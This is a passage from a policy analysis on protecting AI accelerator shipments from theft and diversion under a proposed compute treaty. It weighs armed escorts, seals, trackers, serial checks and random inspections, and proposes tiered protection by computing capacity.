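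The times leave out the weeks a thief might need to find power and cooling. The van is worth about twice as much as the truck of old servers but has less computing capacity. Old servers may be worth more than the table assumes, since Tom's Hardware says five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price. But a B300 server sells in China for more than $1.1 million, so at Chinese prices the van would probably still be worth more than the truck.

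If the only harm from theft is the loss of the hardware's market value, only rack shipments come close to justifying an escort. With a 0.08% chance of loss, guards on a rack shipment would pay for themselves if they prevented about half of thefts. Even guards who prevented every theft would save only about $1,800 on an average van trip and $900 on a truck of A100s, far less than they cost.

A shipment's market value is also a poor reason for a government to pay for an escort. The owner and the insurer already bear the loss if the chips are stolen, and they can hire guards if they think it worthwhile. The government's concern is the harm to everybody else, which depends on what the chips could be used for.

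That harm is much harder to price. If an escort halved the 0.08% chance of loss, the loss would have to do about $45 million of harm to justify the escort. For the truck of A100s, that is about $340,000 per H100-equivalent, more than ten times the price of a new H100. An ordinary crime seems unlikely to do that much harm, but a very small added risk of catastrophe would be enough. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. If losing the truck raised the chance of human extinction by one in two million, and extinction counted as the loss of only one year's output, the expected harm would be over $50 million.

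Nobody can estimate a risk of one in two million, and the same reasoning would justify guarding the van too. When crews are scarce, ranking the shipments is more useful than the absolute figure. An escort on the racks protects about 17 times as much computing capacity as one on the old servers, and 27 times as much as one on the van. By capacity, the racks should come first and the old servers second, but an insurer would guard the van before the old servers.

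### How chips have gone missing

Most of the chips known to have been diverted did not disappear in transit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies account for nearly 90% of those.

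The larger case involves Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They allege that a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the men's direction and that at least $510 million of them went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The contractor has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The vice president has not pleaded guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating.

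The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own visits to its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of those chips went to China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership network may have ties to China. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips in small numbers, at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials.

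Smaller cases follow the same pattern. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes front companies that bought chips legally from American suppliers, named a buyer who never took delivery, and had a broker in Southeast Asia reroute the goods. An armed escort would not have prevented this, because it would have delivered the chips to the smugglers.

Robbery on the road is a smaller problem than smuggling by value, but it is growing. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases involve about $4.2 billion of equipment over two years, if all the allegations are true. Overhaul's figure for AI cargo losses implies about $200 million a year, roughly a tenth of that yearly rate. The number of cargo thefts of all kinds in the United States and Canada fell by 26% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but losses more than doubled to $304.6 million, according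 to Tom's Hardware. The two problems may overlap, because an industry group estimates that six or seven in ten stolen loads of all kinds go overseas (Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*).

Even on the road, thieves mostly use deception. Overhaul found it in 92% of thefts of valuable technology shipments, according to Dagens PS's *Stal Nvidia-lastbilar från AI-bolag*. In one case, on 29 August 2026, a truck with a food company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery in Texas. The buyers noticed in early September that nothing had arrived, and police received a report on 13 September. By 9 November there had been no arrests and no recovery, according to RedState's *$11.4 Million in Nvidia Hardware Is Missing* (2026). The police have not confirmed the reported value of $11.4 million or said how the driver got the job.

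Thieves have also stolen escorted shipments. Two trucks of AI hardware disappeared in California after other drivers struck the private escort cars behind them. One escort car spun off the road, and the trucks kept going. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes two similar thefts, one of a $13 million load with off-duty police officers among its escorts. All these accounts rely heavily on the same private investigator and may partly describe the same events. According to TechSpot, WIRED, which broke the story, could not verify the first two thefts because the investigator gave too little detail, but two other freight-security specialists supported his account.

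If the accounts are right, the truck drivers were probably working with the thieves. In that case, guards following in a car can do little once someone rams it. A guard in the cab would be harder to separate from the truck, and a government-vetted driver might make the guard unnecessary. We can learn little from these cases about how often escorts succeed, because nobody reports the trucks that arrive safely.

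An escort can also attract thieves by showing which truck is worth robbing. In September thieves in Fremont, California, stole two trailers that a company had been using to test self-driving trucks. The trailers held only sand, but at least one had Nvidia's name on it.

### What else could protect a load

Seals, trackers and counts cost far less than guards, but each leaves some kinds of loss undetected. The table compares them with an escort in four situations based on the cases above.

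| Measure | False carrier collects the load | Driver works with thieves | Owner ships dummies with real labels | Buyer is a front for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | No help | Shows tampering if the truck arrives | No help | No help |
| Tracker | May show the route, if thieves don't find or fake it | The same | No help | No help |
| Serial numbers read on arrival | Reveal the loss | Reveal the loss | No help | No help |
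| Chips switched on and tested on arrival | Reveal the loss | Reveal the loss | Reveals the dummies | No help |
| On-chip location check | Little help until the chips run | The same | May show the real chips elsewhere | May reveal a later move |
| Armed escort | Helps if guards check the driver's identity | Helps if a guard rides in the cab | No help | No help |

In one of the recent thefts, investigators found that the truck's reported coordinates were apparently false, so the monitoring system could not show where the $10 million load had gone. A second tracker hidden among the servers would be harder to fake, because thieves would have to find it first.

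Serial numbers are useful after a theft. In Brazil, thieves took two pallets of Nvidia gaming cards from São Paulo's main airport, and a photograph in an online advertisement showed the serial number of one of them (Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*). A treaty's register of serial numbers would make any stolen accelerator recognisable in the same way, but a government that wanted the chips for itself would be unlikely to advertise them.

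Counting servers can't expose a careful cheat. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the men showed inspectors, including a US Department of Commerce officer, dummy servers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the boxes and labels looked genuine and that the men allegedly used a hair dryer to attach the serial numbers.

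Inspectors would not have to switch on every server to catch such a trick. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by a Washington think tank, gives a formula for the number of chips to check:

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the total number of chips, N the number missing and p the required chance of finding at least one missing chip. For a million exported chips with 10,000 missing, 229 random checks give a 90% chance. By the same formula, if someone has replaced 20 of the 416 accelerators on a truck with dead boards, inspectors need to test 47 at random for a 90% chance of finding one. Those 47 would be spread over about 31 of the 52 servers, so inspectors at a working data centre might as well test every accelerator. Sampling saves more time at a warehouse, where technicians would have to arrange power for each server they tested.

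On-chip location checks would be little use until the chips were running again. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests using them to decide when to order a video or on-site inspection, but warns that cheats could stage a video or generate one with AI. Scher and colleagues propose adding tracking to existing chips through a firmware (low-level software) update. They expect it to work better against private smugglers than against states, and an owner could refuse the update.

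### Checking loads at random

The earlier example of random testing follows from a general formula. If inspectors check a share p of all loads, chosen at random, and a cheat has tampered with n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Which shipments justify an escort depends on how many loads a cheat must tamper with. The table assumes the cheat wants about 5,000 accelerators, the size of the pool that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests for a large training run. The cheat can take a few chips from each of many loads or replace a few whole loads with dummies.

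| Share of loads checked | 250 loads, 20 chips from each | 25 loads, 200 chips from each | 6 loads of GB300 racks, all 864 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 40% | 11% |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 93% | 47% |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 88% |

Randomly checking 2% of loads is enough to catch someone who steals a little from many loads, but it would probably miss someone who replaced six truckloads. A cheat needs so few truckloads of racks that a random check is unlikely to find one in time, which is a better reason to escort every truck of racks than their market value.

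The formula assumes that inspectors always notice tampering when they check a load. If they miss it half the time, checking 10% of loads is only as effective as checking 5% perfectly, and the chance of catching the cheat who tampers with 25 loads falls from 93% to 72%. Checking a few loads thoroughly may therefore be better than checking many quickly.

Another weakness of random accompaniment is that the formula holds only if a cheat has to act before learning which loads inspectors will check, but the driver of an accompanied truck can see the inspector.

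Inspectors can keep their choice of loads secret for long enough in two ways. They can arrive unannounced at the loading dock once the owner has sealed the crates, which catches owners who have already packed dummies. Or they can choose loads after the trucks have left, then meet the trucks on the road or test the contents on arrival. An inspector who rides along from the start mainly protects that one load, so governments should save such trips for loads worth protecting individually.

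Random checks would also free scarce staff. In the small-cluster case, two inspectors on each of 1,440 four-day convoys would use about 11,500 inspector-days. Accompanying only one convoy in ten, chosen at random, would save about 10,400 of those days, nearly a third of all the inspection work in the campaign. Inspectors would use some of that time to test servers on arrival.

### Three tiers

A workable scheme would sort shipments by computing capacity, because market value already gives owners a reason to protect their own loads. The thresholds could reasonably be based on how long a load would take to reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ limit. Police learned of the Oakland theft after 15 days. About 800 H100s running without interruption could reach the limit in that time, so escorting loads of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more would cover most of those that could break the ban before anyone started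 looking for them.

| Capacity of the consignment | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 H100-equivalents | Less than 12 days | Vetted driver, armed escort with a guard in the cab, inspector on board, every server tested on arrival |
| 100 to 1,000 | 12 to 117 days | Vetted driver, seal, hidden tracker, serial numbers read at both ends, one load in ten tested without warning |
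| Less than 100 | More than 117 days | Seal, tracker, serial numbers read at both ends, one load in fifty tested without warning |

Chips on their way to a warehouse or a shredder should move up a tier, because the recipient won't need them to work. The truck of racks would get an escort. The A100 servers would be in the middle tier and the van in the lowest, even though the van's cargo is worth more than the servers.

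The threshold could reasonably be set elsewhere. If the main fear is further training of an existing model, where the limit is 10²³ operations, a load of 80 H100-equivalents could reach it in 15 days, so the van carrying it would need guards. If receiving sites had to report a missing load within three days, by the same reasoning only loads above about 3,900 H100-equivalents would need an escort, which is more than a truck of GB300 racks carries. Prompt reporting could therefore replace many guards. But starting a search sooner doesn't guarantee finding the chips, and the Oakland pallets were still missing after ten weeks.

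The scheme would cut the number of crews sharply. About a quarter of the world's accelerators are Blackwells, and a full truck of 416 of them in servers has a capacity of 1,040 H100-equivalents, just above the threshold. If small clusters have the same mix of chips, about a quarter of their loads would need an escort, so the scheme would need 17 crews instead of 69. If it also covered clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, with their Blackwell chips in racks, it would need about 30 crews instead of 141. Small owners probably have older chips than average, so these figures may be too high.

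Owners could still split their loads to avoid an escort. Leaving one pallet of two servers off a full Blackwell truck would bring it down to exactly 1,000 H100-equivalents, few enough to travel without guards. A determined cheat could split a truck of racks among 22 vans, each carrying no more than 100. Article V of the MIRI draft forbids owners to split a cluster to avoid consolidation, but it does not mention splitting shipments. American export rules already exempt small consignments and forbid exporters to split orders to qualify. CNAS notes that smugglers could ignore such a rule.

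The better defence, as suggested earlier, is to add up each owner's shipments over a month. The 22 vans would then count as one consignment and travel together with a single escort. Even if the secretariat failed to connect the vans, splitting the shipment would not help a cheat much. If all 22 carried dummies and inspectors tested one van in ten, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. A cheat who tampered with a single van would probably escape detection, but would gain fewer than 100 H100-equivalents and need about four months to reach 10²⁴ operations.

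Adding up each owner's shipments works only if the secretariat knows who the owners are. Twenty-two front companies could each send one van, and Megaspeed's ownership is still unclear after years of scrutiny. Avellar recommends that exporters search company filings for hidden links between buyers, and a secretariat could do the same for shippers. A clerk who finds that two owners share a director may do more to prevent diversion than a crew of guards, and can check many more shipments a day.
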